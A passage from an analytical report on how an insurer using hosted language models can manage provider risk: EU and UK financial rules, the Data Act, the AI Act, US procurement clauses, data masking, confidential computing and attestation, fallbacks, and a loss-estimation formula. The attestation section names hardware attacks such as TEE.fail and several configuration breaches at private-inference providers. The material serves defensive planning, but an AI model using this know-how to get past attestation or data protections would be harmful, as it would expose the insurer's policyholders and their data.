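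Exit plans can hide the same problem. If every insurer names the same second provider as its fallback, each plan looks sound by itself, but that provider may not have enough computing capacity if they all switch at once. An insurer can't see this from its own plan because it doesn't know what the others have planned.

### What European financial firms must agree with suppliers

Financial regulators have the most developed rules on concentration risk. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers and most other financial companies. It governs their use of information and communication technology (ICT) services, a category broad enough to include a hosted model. Most of its duties fall on the customer. The insurer must:

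1. keep a register of its ICT contracts, showing which functions each one supports and which important subcontractors stand behind it, and give it to its regulator;
2. consider, before signing a contract for a critical or important function, how hard the supplier would be to replace;
3. include certain terms in the contract;
4. have a tested plan for leaving any supplier that supports such a function.

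A function is critical or important if its failure would materially harm the company's finances or the continuity of its services. Sorting most of an insurer's claims would probably qualify.

Every ICT contract must specify where the supplier will process the data, require the supplier to give notice before changing that location, and guarantee the return of the customer's data in a usable form. For critical functions, the contract must also set precise performance targets, let the customer and its regulator inspect the supplier, and require the supplier to keep serving the customer during a transition period after the contract ends. An insurer with an ordinary account could hardly win these terms alone, but every bank and insurer in the EU has to ask for them, so a provider that refuses gives up much of the financial market.

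The supplier must also report developments that might materially affect its ability to meet the agreed service levels. This duty covers a change in the model's behaviour only if the contract sets a target for the model's accuracy on test claims, not just for the service's availability.

### Who supervises the providers

DORA also lets the three European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate the regulation of banking, insurance and securities markets, oversee the most important suppliers directly. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities began by collecting the registers that financial companies keep. From these, they can see, for example, how many firms rely on one supplier and whether several apparently separate services run on the same cloud, which no single insurer can see.

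On 18 November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities published their first list of critical suppliers, naming 19 companies. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as a mix of cloud providers, data centres, network operators and financial technology companies. The list includes AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

An insurer's protection therefore depends on where it buys the model. Its direct supplier is under European supervision if it buys Claude through Amazon Bedrock, but not if it buys from Anthropic. Even on Bedrock, the supervisors oversee how AWS runs its services, while Anthropic decides how to train the next Claude. Google comes closest to direct coverage, because the same corporate group trains Gemini and sells it through the designated cloud company.

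The supervisors can demand documents, inspect a supplier and recommend changes. If a supplier withholds information, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover a day for up to six months, but they can't fine it for rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can order financial companies to stop using the supplier, which would cause the insurer the disruption that the rules are meant to prevent.

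Britain has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury may designate a supplier only if failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. The rules took effect in January 2025 but applied to no supplier until the Treasury designated the first four in July 2026. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) lists them as AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle in *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA jointly oversee these companies, but only for the services they provide to financial firms.

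The British rules cover change in more detail than DORA does. A designated supplier must have a systematic way of managing changes to its most important services, and must prepare for the orderly end of a service. A regulator could use the first duty to ask why a cloud company rerouted a model's traffic without testing the effect on banks. The regulator would have more trouble using that duty against Anthropic or OpenAI, which the Treasury has not designated.

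That may change. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee welcomed the first designations but said that the government may need to add specific AI firms as their use in finance grows. One reason to wait is that models are easier to replace than cloud services, and substitutability is one of DORA's tests for designation. But large financial firms probably switch models much more slowly than customers on public gateways do, and a supervisor that waits until they cannot switch at all will be too late to prevent much of their dependence.

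### The right to switch, and whether it covers a model

An exit plan works better if the old supplier has to cooperate. Apart from Article 13, which deals with unfair terms, the EU's Data Act gives customers of "data processing services" a right to switch. These rules have applied since 12 September 2025, and they cover all industries:

1. The provider may require at most two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave.
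2. It then has 30 days to complete the transfer. If it can show that this isn't technically feasible, it may take up to seven months. The customer may also extend the period once.
3. The customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

The provider may currently charge no more than the costs it incurs directly because of the switch. From 12 January 2027, it may not charge for switching at all. But under the Act, a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early is not a switching charge. An insurer that has promised three years of minimum spending could therefore still owe the provider a penalty for leaving early, even if moving its data is free.

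It is unclear whether a hosted model counts as a data processing service. The Act defines one as a digital service that gives customers on-demand network access to a "shared pool of configurable, scalable and elastic computing resources" that they can obtain quickly with little help from the provider. An AI provider's API fits much of this, since many customers share the chips and use as much as they need. The Act also covers ordinary online software, even though its users never configure a server. But a provider could argue that the insurer is buying answers rather than computing resources and has no control over how the provider produces them.

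The first reading seems better to me in ordinary cases, but no court has settled the point.

The case for coverage is stronger for Bedrock and Google's managed service, because they are part of cloud platforms that the Act was plainly meant to cover.

Even if the rules apply, the insurer couldn't take everything with it. It could export its prompts, stored answers and training examples, but the Act excludes material protected by the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets. A provider would surely argue that the exclusion covers the weights of a model the insurer has fine-tuned.

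### What the AI Act makes providers disclose

The EU's AI Act regulates the models themselves. Since August 2025, a company that releases a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to give documentation to businesses that build the model into their own AI systems. It must describe:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the uses its maker forbids;
- its release date, architecture and size;
- the inputs it accepts and the outputs it produces, including their maximum length;
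- what a business needs in order to integrate it;
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the maker selected them.

The documentation must give these businesses a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and the maker must keep it up to date. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promised to answer requests for more information, normally within 14 days. Makers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act.

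None of this creates a right to advance notice of a change in a model's behaviour. A provider could make its model more likely to flag handwritten invoices as suspicious and update the document later, or not at all if the change didn't affect its contents. The duty also helps only businesses that build AI systems, so an insurer that buys a finished claims tool has to get its information from the toolmaker.

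Once they apply, the Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems will require a written agreement between the builder of such a system and the suppliers of its components. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the builder needs to comply with the Act. The high-risk list includes AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance, but not AI that sorts claims for burst pipes.

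### American purchasing rules

The US government relies more on its power as a customer. In Memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), the White House's budget office tells federal agencies what to require when they buy AI. The memorandum covers contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025 and older contracts renewed since then. It excludes national security systems and the intelligence agencies, so it offered little guidance for the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

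The memorandum requires contracts to permanently forbid suppliers from training commercial or public AI on an agency's non-public inputs and outputs unless the agency explicitly agrees. Suppliers may collect and keep agency data only when the contract's purpose reasonably requires it.

Agencies must also include terms that reduce lock-in, such as portable data and models, knowledge transfer to the agency, and clear prices and licences. In a footnote, the memorandum suggests favouring suppliers that don't require minimum spending or exclusive discounts, which it treats as arrangements that concentrate spending with one supplier. These arrangements closely resemble the multi-year contracts that Anthropic has been offering businesses.

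The memorandum is less strict about changes in a system's behaviour. Agencies must be able to test a system regularly, using data that the supplier can't see. But it only encourages them to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the supplier restore the old version if the new one fails. Agencies need only consider asking for notice of new features.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that much of the government uses, turned some of this guidance into a standard clause in 2026. The clause's first draft appeared on 6 March, three days after the formal determination against Anthropic. It would have licensed the government to use AI "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It would also have barred an AI system from refusing work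 because of its supplier's policies, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA removed both provisions in June after suppliers objected.

The final clause took effect on 19 October. It applies when an agency buys a language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, and the model handles government data. It overrides conflicting terms in the supplier's policies and click-through agreements, according to Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A supplier therefore can't weaken these protections by posting new terms on its website.

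Besides the text of prompts, the clause protects "government usage context", which it defines as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how it works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. For example, a provider might learn from a jump in requests about one industry that an agency was preparing an investigation. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) traces the idea to Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University. Few commercial contracts address what a provider can learn from usage in this way.

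For changes in the model, the clause has three main provisions, which Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy:

1. Before replacing a model, the supplier must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
2. Within seven days of identifying a material change that makes the system perform worse, or weakens its safeguards, the supplier must explain the change and the harm it found.
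3. The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff actually use it.

The third provision matters because a test of the model alone could miss a hidden instruction or a fault in a router. For agents, the supplier must also summarize which models handled the work and whether people had access to it, as far as the system records this.

The seven days start when the supplier identifies the change, so they give the agency no advance warning. They also don't protect it from a fault the supplier hasn't noticed, as with the misrouted requests on Anthropic's servers in 2025.

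The supplier is often not the model's provider. If an agency buys a document tool built on Claude, the toolmaker can't keep Claude running after Anthropic retires it. Zava notes that in this case the toolmaker need only pass on Anthropic's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available.

### Which rules reach which changes

These rules work in different ways, and most are much better at dealing with one kind of change than another.

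| Tool | Data use | Behaviour | Access and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure, as in the AI Act and DORA's registers | Origin of training data; important subcontractors | A general description of the model | Shows regulators who depends on whom |
| Notice, as in the GSA clause and DORA contracts | Warning before data moves, under DORA | Notice of a known decline, under the GSA clause | Time to test a replacement model |
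| Exit rights, as in the Data Act and DORA | Return and deletion of data | A way out once the deployer notices | Lower cost of leaving, but no limit on prices |
| Direct supervision, as in DORA and the UK | Inspection of the supplier's systems | Mainly reliability; change management in the UK | Continuity of service, not its price |
| Competition orders, as in the WhatsApp case | Possible if a dominant company imposes unfair terms | Little use so far | Can restore access and even set the price at zero |

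M-25-22's ban on training doesn't belong in any of these rows, because it prohibits a change instead of helping the customer respond to one. Such a ban is fairly easy to write for data, because "do not train on this" has a clear meaning. Regulators can't simply ban changes in a model's behavior, because improvements and safety fixes also change its answers. Someone has to specify which answers matter and how much worse they may get, and regulators don't know enough about each deployer's work to do that.

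Only direct supervision and competition orders let an authority act against a provider without first finding a deployer willing to complain or leave. Supervision can also uncover changes that customers would never notice. For example, an inspector with access to a provider's logs could check whether staff read stored claims, which can't be determined by testing the model's answers.

### Objections

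Much of the cost of complying with the rules doesn't depend on a provider's size. If compliance takes lawyers and engineers worth $5 million a year, that is less than 0.01% of Anthropic's sales at its third-quarter rate of revenue, but 10% of sales for a start-up that sells $50 million a year. PSC (2026), an association of federal contractors, asked GSA to phase in the June draft of its clause and reduce burdens that would fall disproportionately on some companies. It also objected that suppliers couldn't realistically pass the clause's duties on to developers of open-weight models. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download may have no contract with a company that uses them, and may not know that the company exists.

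GSA's final version addresses part of this criticism. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a supplier now has to pass duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data. The final clause also exempts fully open models from the foreign-control requirements that suppliers must pass down, but not models released with only their weights. This could limit an agency's options for leaving a closed provider, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

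Rules can also slow safety fixes if they require a provider to keep a vulnerable version running for another 30 days so that customers can compare answers. The GSA clause avoids the worst of this problem by requiring only reasonable efforts and by letting the provider explain a harmful change after making it. However, this flexibility means that the provider largely decides what counts as reasonable.

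Supervision may also strengthen the market position of the supervised companies. An insurer's compliance staff may feel safer buying models from a designated cloud company, even though designation means only that the company's failure would do a lot of damage. British rules forbid designated suppliers to present their status as an endorsement, but cautious buyers may still see it as one. If enough insurers chose designated suppliers for this reason, the regime would increase the market concentration that led to it.

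Public buyers bring a further risk, because a large customer can influence a model that others also use. The GSA clause lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that this phrase could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause was much better than the drafts but still left some room for an official to "force the hand of a vendor". If a provider adjusted its general model to satisfy that official, the answers the insurer gets could change too, and the clause would give the insurer no right to an explanation.

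## How to reduce the exposure and estimate what remains

A regulator may restore a service months after a provider withdraws it, but the insurer has claims to sort the next morning, so the insurer has to arrange most of its own protection. Some defences limit what the provider can see, and others help the insurer leave the provider faster. Hardly any do both, and a few add another company that could read the claims.

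### Sending less data

A provider can't misuse a bank account number it never received. A model deciding whether a policy covers a burst pipe needs a description of what happened and the repair cost, but seldom the policyholder's identity. The insurer's software can replace names, addresses and account numbers with placeholders before it sends the claim, then restore them in the answer. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model that finds and masks personal information in text. The insurer can run it on its own machines, so the names don't have to reach OpenAI or anybody else.

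Masking never removes every identifying detail. For example, a claim about a fire in a village's only bakery identifies the baker without a name. Masking can also make the model worse at its job. If the filter gives a claimant a new placeholder each time, the model can't link four burst-pipe claims made by the same person in a year. Reusing the same placeholder solves that problem, but it also lets the provider link the person's claims.

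The insurer's own secrets are harder to hide, because a model has to read a fraud rule to apply it. The insurer could ask the model only to extract facts from each claim, such as the date and the repair cost, and apply the rules in its own software. This protects the rules but makes less use of the model's judgement. The provider can still change the model's behaviour or price, however little the insurer sends.

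### Holding the logs and the keys

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing let customers hold the records that the provider's safety software needs. OpenAI's system can also use records that OpenAI stores but the customer encrypts with its own keys, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Either arrangement makes it much harder for the provider's staff, or a thief who copies the provider's storage, to read old claims.

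The provider's software still has to decrypt each claim to run the model on it, so the insurer has to trust the provider not to keep another copy at that moment. Zero retention also moves the burden of investigation to the customer instead of removing it, according to Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted by CBINEWS. If OpenAI warns that someone may be using the insurer's API key to plan a cyberattack, the insurer's staff have to search the logs themselves. A small insurer may have nobody who knows what to look for.

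### How attestation works

Confidential computing is meant to protect a claim while the model processes it, which ordinary encryption does not do, as Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a machine whose memory the hardware encrypts. Even an administrator with full control of the rest of the machine should see only encrypted data.

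The insurer can't inspect the machine, so it needs evidence that the machine has this protection and is running the right program. Attestation supplies that evidence. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system that works as follows on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA chip:

1. When the machine starts, the hardware computes a digital fingerprint, called a measurement, of the software it loads. The program inside the protected environment creates a public key and a private key, and the private key never leaves.
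2. The processor and the AI chip each produce a signed report on their own state. NVIDIA builds the signing key into its chips during manufacture, and no software can read it.
3. An outside verifier, here a service run by Intel, checks both reports and signs a single token that covers them. The token includes a hash (a short code computed from data) of the machine's public key and a one-time number.
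4. Before sending anything, the insurer's software checks that the verifier's signature is genuine. It also checks that the measurement matches the published value for the approved program and that nobody has switched on debugging. Finally, it recomputes the hash to confirm that the public key it received belongs to the machine in the token.
5. The insurer's software uses that key to encrypt the claim. The provider's gateway forwards the encrypted claim but cannot read it.
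6. The program decrypts the claim, runs the model and encrypts the answer. It wipes the claim before the answer leaves, along with the model's working data, from which somebody could reconstruct the prompt.

Without the check on the public key, a dishonest provider could show a genuine report from a protected machine together with the key of an unprotected one. The insurer would then encrypt its claims for a machine that nobody had checked.

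The protection can have little effect on speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on NVIDIA's H100 chips. On the newer B200, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a loss of 1–3% with careful configuration but 30–40% with standard settings. *Mind the Trust Gap* (Hazy Research, 2025) describes a research prototype that added less than 1% to the response time for long inputs to a fairly large model. A provider could in theory compute on a claim without decrypting it, but one system of that kind produces about 0.2 tokens per second, so a 200-token answer would take more than a quarter of an hour.

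Few customers can yet buy this protection for the leading closed models. OpenAI began testing a service called Private Inference with a small group of customers on 25 November 2026 and has not announced a price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). Cohere, a Canadian AI company, announced its own version in September.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

A valid measurement establishes which program is running, but not what that program does. A provider could write a program that copies every claim to a log, and its attestation would still be genuine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) that if the model's owner builds the program alone, customers can't be sure that it contains no way to reveal their data. The best remedy is to publish the source code and a build process that gives the same result every time. Anybody can then rebuild the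 program and compare fingerprints.

By mid-2026 no large company had fully done this. *OpenPcc* surveyed the designs of Apple, Google and Anthropic and found that Apple published its finished programs but only part of the source and build process, while the other two published neither. Apple also makes and vouches for its own hardware, so users have no independent party to rely on. Kerner reports that Cohere plans to open its serving software to outside auditors.

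Attestation might also fail to reveal a change of model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general program that can load many different models, since it needs fewer updates and audits. But the program's measurement is the same whichever model it loads. An insurer that wants proof it is getting its pinned version also needs the attestation report to include a fingerprint of the weights, which a provider could supply without revealing the weights themselves.

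The hardware has weaknesses too. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that takes about three minutes and involves taking over the operating system and fitting a small device between a memory chip and its slot. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker can then extract the keys that sign attestations and can run AI workloads without any protection. The insurer's checks would still succeed. An outsider would have trouble getting into a data centre to do this, but the provider or its cloud company already has physical access.

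So far, ordinary mistakes seem to have caused more trouble than attacks on hardware. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reviews several failures from November:

- The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them. This exposed a breach at Phala, which sells only protected services. The breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers.
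- NEAR AI, a similar company, had never set an administrator password on the software that served its models. An attacker reached that software through a second bug and ran malicious code inside the protected environment.
- Venice, which resells such services, sent the key for encrypting the answer outside the encrypted part of the request. Anyone in control of Venice's servers could have substituted another key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews had missed this, including Miller's own.

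These are small companies, and a leading provider would probably configure its servers more carefully. But the insurer should still ask who has audited the whole route its claims take, including the part outside the protected machine. It should also ask about safety monitoring because, as *private ai clouds are the future of inference* argues, users still have to trust whatever system looks for abuse.

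Confidential computing is therefore a good defence against a curious employee or a provider that might loosen its data rules, and a weaker one against a malicious company that owns the servers. It gives the insurer no protection against losing access. NVIDIA notes in its threat model that the operator can still switch off the machine, block the network or refuse to start the service.

### Terms that match the time needed to leave

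Anthropic's and AWS's standard contracts let either company end the relationship on 30 days' notice. If the insurer needs 60 days to leave, the contract doesn't guarantee service for the last 30. The insurer should ask for at least as much notice as it needs to leave, both before termination and before the provider retires a pinned version. An insurer too small to negotiate can work on shortening its exit to 30 days.

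A customer can also ask for evidence about matters it can't test, such as who reads stored claims. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends independent assessments at least once a year and after significant changes. A customer that gets the results learns more than it would from a written promise, though with yearly assessments a change could go undetected for most of a year.

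Negotiated terms are least useful in an emergency, because a promised notice period won't hold off sanctions or a suspension for security reasons.

### One interface, several models

The insurer can place a layer of its own software between its claims system and the models. Its programmers can then change models by altering one setting instead of rewriting every program that calls the old model. The layer removes only a small part of the switching cost.

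If another company runs the layer, that company can usually read the claims and decides which suppliers remain available. OpenRouter disconnected three suppliers after Moore's test, apparently including Phala. According to Miller, OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day and sent nothing after 11 November. OpenRouter had a good security reason, but a customer that relied on that route would have needed a replacement immediately.

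Automatic switching is also risky if the layer responds to an error by sending claims to whichever model is available. The insurer's own system would then switch models silently, as Google did to users of its older Gemini models. The insurer should allow the layer to use only models that have passed its tests on old claims.

### A fallback that doesn't fail at the same time

Naming a second provider in a contingency plan isn't much protection until somebody has tried to use that provider. To prepare and test a fallback, the insurer would get the legal approvals in advance, adapt the prompt, and rerun its old claims whenever either model changes. It could also send the fallback perhaps 2% of live claims, and occasionally switch off the main provider for an afternoon to see whether the second account has enough capacity. This defence against losing access increases the exposure of data, because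 two companies would then receive claims.

The fallback must also be independent of the main provider, which is hard to judge from a list of company names. Phala's *Inférence privée* lists seven suppliers behind one gateway, but four of them serve versions of a single open-weight model, GLM 5.3. If the insurer's regulator objected to that model, or somebody found a serious flaw in it, all four would become unusable at once.

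| Main provider | Fallback | What they share | What could remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude from Anthropic | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | The upstream model | Anthropic stops offering the model |
| Claude on Bedrock | Another company's model on Bedrock | The cloud and the customer's account | AWS suspends the account |
| Claude from Anthropic | GPT from OpenAI | American jurisdiction | The US sanctions one of the insurer's shareholders |
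| GLM 5.3 from one host | GLM 5.3 from another | The upstream model | A flaw in the model, or a ban on it |
| NEAR AI | Phala | Underlying security software | A flaw in that software |

Some shared dependencies are acceptable. Claude on Bedrock is a good fallback if the insurer's main worry is an outage on Anthropic's own servers, and it needs almost no new testing. The insurer should choose a fallback based on the event it is meant to survive.

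### Running an open-weight model

Running an open-weight model on its own machines is the only defence that protects the insurer against all three kinds of change. The insurer then has to pay for hardware, use a somewhat weaker model and accept whatever the model's maker trained into it.

An insurer that runs its own model also becomes responsible for security. NEAR AI left SGLang, an open-source tool that such an insurer might well use, without an administrator password. A large provider has a team that watches for such mistakes, so a small insurer that leaves its provider to escape its power could make its claims easier to steal.

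Google sells something in between. Its Distributed Cloud runs closed Gemini models inside the customer's own data centre, and one version has no outside connection, according to SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers*. Google Cloud has also offered newer Gemini Flash models in preview to customers with connected installations. In the disconnected version, Google couldn't quietly collect claims or reroute them to another model, but the insurer would still depend on Google for its licence and every new version.

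An open-weight model makes more sense as the fallback for many deployers. It doesn't need to match the best closed model if it only has to sort claims for a few weeks. It also avoids most of the shared dependencies in the table, provided the insurer keeps the model on its own hardware and not in a cloud account that the main provider's partner controls.

### Estimating the loss from a cut-off

To decide how much to spend on these defences, the insurer can estimate its expected yearly loss from one kind of change at a time:

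yearly loss = f × (h × d + c × x + R − V)

Here f is the number of times a year the change happens. The insurer suffers a daily harm h for the d days before it detects the change, then a daily loss c for the x days it needs to leave. R is the cost of rebuilding its system with another provider, and V is the amount it recovers by legal action.

Suppose the provider cuts off the insurer's access about once in ten years, so f is 0.1. The insurer notices at once and recovers nothing, so d and V are both zero. Until it has moved to another model, it pays temporary staff $20,000 a day to sort claims by hand. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year receives about 274 a day, so this is about $73 a claim. If it needs 60 days to leave and $200,000 to rebuild, the expected loss is:

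0.1 × ($20,000 × 60 + $200,000) = $140,000 a year

A tested fallback might reduce the exit to 5 days and the rebuilding cost to $50,000:

0.1 × ($20,000 × 5 + $50,000) = $15,000 a year

The fallback seems to save $125,000 a year, but only if it always works. Suppose that it fails together with the main provider one time in five, and that the insurer then faces the full 60 days and $200,000:

0.8 × $15,000 + 0.2 × $140,000 = $40,000 a year

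The fallback is therefore worth up to $100,000 a year. If the two providers shared so much that they failed together four times in five, the expected loss would be $115,000 and the fallback would be worth $25,000.

The insurer can use the same arithmetic to value contract terms. If it had no fallback but could rely on 30 days' notice, it would sort claims by hand for 30 days instead of 60, and its expected loss would fall from $140,000 to $80,000. It should count only the cutoffs that the notice would cover, which excludes suspensions for security or sanctions.

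### How little the record says about frequency

All the other numbers in the formula come from the insurer's own business, and it can check some of them with a drill. The frequency is mostly a guess, since the famous disputes over access don't supply one. Changing the guess changes every result in proportion:

| Frequency of cut-offs | Loss without a fallback | Loss with a fallback that fails one time in five | Most the fallback is worth |
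|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 a year (once in 50 years) | $28,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| 0.1 a year (once in 10 years) | $140,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.3 a year (about once in 3 years) | $420,000 | $120,000 | $300,000 |

The insurer's own experience doesn't narrow this range much. Suppose it has used hosted models for three years without a cut-off. The chance of that is 94% if the frequency is 0.02 cut-offs a year, and 41% if it is 0.3. Even if cut-offs came once a year on average, about one insurer in twenty would go three years without one.

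It is easier to calculate how frequent cut-offs must be to justify the fallback than to predict how frequent they will be. In this example, the fallback saves an average of $1 million each time the provider cuts the insurer off. If keeping it ready costs $50,000 a year, it pays for itself when cut-offs happen more than once every 20 years on average (0.05 times a year). The managers don't have to agree on whether the frequency is 0.1 or 0.3, because the fallback is worth buying in either case. Their disagreement matters only if some of them believe the frequency is below 0.05.

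### When to plan for the worst case

An average is a reasonable guide to losses that the insurer could absorb several times over, but a poor one when a single event could bankrupt it or make it miss legal deadlines for paying claims. The $40,000 average includes a one-in-fifty chance each year of losing both providers, which would cost $1.4 million.

Suppose the insurer could also keep an open-weight model ready for $30,000 a year, which would reduce the cost of losing both providers to $150,000. The model would save an average of $25,000 a year, less than its price, so the insurer would decline it if it considered only expected losses. If the insurer has just $1 million in reserve, it should pay anyway. It can first set a limit, such as ten days on how long any cut-off may stop automated sorting, and then look for the cheapest defences that stay within it.

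Planning for the worst case also makes sense when the insurer can't give even a rough range for the frequency or can't undo the harm. But the insurer has to apply this rule selectively, because almost any supplier could ruin it in some imaginable way, and preparing fully for each would cost more than the claims system saves.

### When leaving doesn't undo the harm

The same formula covers a change in data use, but leaving the provider quickly helps much less. Suppose the provider starts keeping claims it had promised to delete. Each day's claims add $500 of expected harm from leaks, fines and lost customers. Tests of the model's answers can't detect the retention, so assume a yearly audit reveals it after 300 days.

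By then the insurer's expected harm has reached $150,000. Leaving won't undo it, because the provider still has the claims and may already have passed some to a court or lost them to a thief. A 60-day exit adds another $30,000, for a total of $180,000, not counting the cost of rebuilding. A fallback that shortens the exit to 5 days lowers the total to $152,500, preventing only $27,500 of the harm. Masking that removed 80% of the harm from each claim would prevent $144,000, because it would work from the first day.

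The insurer can also demand deletion, but it would again have to take the provider's word for it. With liability capped at a year's fees, an insurer that pays $60,000 a year for the model would recover at most a third of the $180,000. These figures all assume that somebody finds out. If nobody does, d keeps growing for as long as the insurer remains a customer.

### A threat register for the insurer

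The insurer can record the results in a threat register, a table of the changes it has considered and its response to each. This register assumes that the insurer uses a pinned Claude model through Anthropic's API, has zero data retention, masks names, and keeps a tested fallback with another company. The insurer should revise the register whenever it renews the contract or starts using a new model.

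| Possible change | Assumption about the provider | How the insurer would notice | Defence | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new model requires 30-day retention | Opportunistic | The API rejects its requests | Stay on the pinned model, or hold the logs itself | The pinned model will retire |
| The provider secretly keeps or trains on claims | Covert | Probably only through an audit or a leak | Masking; an attested service once one is available | Everything already sent |
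| A court or government demands stored claims | Compelled | Perhaps a notice from the provider | Zero retention and masking | Content that safety software flagged |
| The pinned model retires | Trusted | An email, and a date in the calendar | Test the successor on old claims at once | Errors that the tests miss |
| A new classifier or a router fault changes the sorting | Trusted, but fallible | Daily checks; refusals counted by type of claim | Staff review samples; move affected claims to the fallback | Claims sorted wrongly before detection |
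| The provider serves a cheaper or compressed model | Covert | Comparison with stored answers | Move to the fallback | Changes too small for the tests |
| A manipulated or faulty answer triggers a payment | Malicious or fallible | Daily reconciliation of payments | A payment limit, above which staff must approve | Many small wrong payments |
| The provider suspends the account or changes who is eligible | Opportunistic or compelled | Requests fail at once | Tested fallback; sorting by hand for five days | About $40,000 a year, and a small chance of losing $1.4 million |
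| The price rises at renewal | Opportunistic | The renewal offer | A quote from the fallback provider | Rises smaller than the cost of switching |
| A software supplier turns on a new model | Outside the provider's control | Only if the supplier reports it | A contract term that requires notice and approval | A supplier that forgets to ask |
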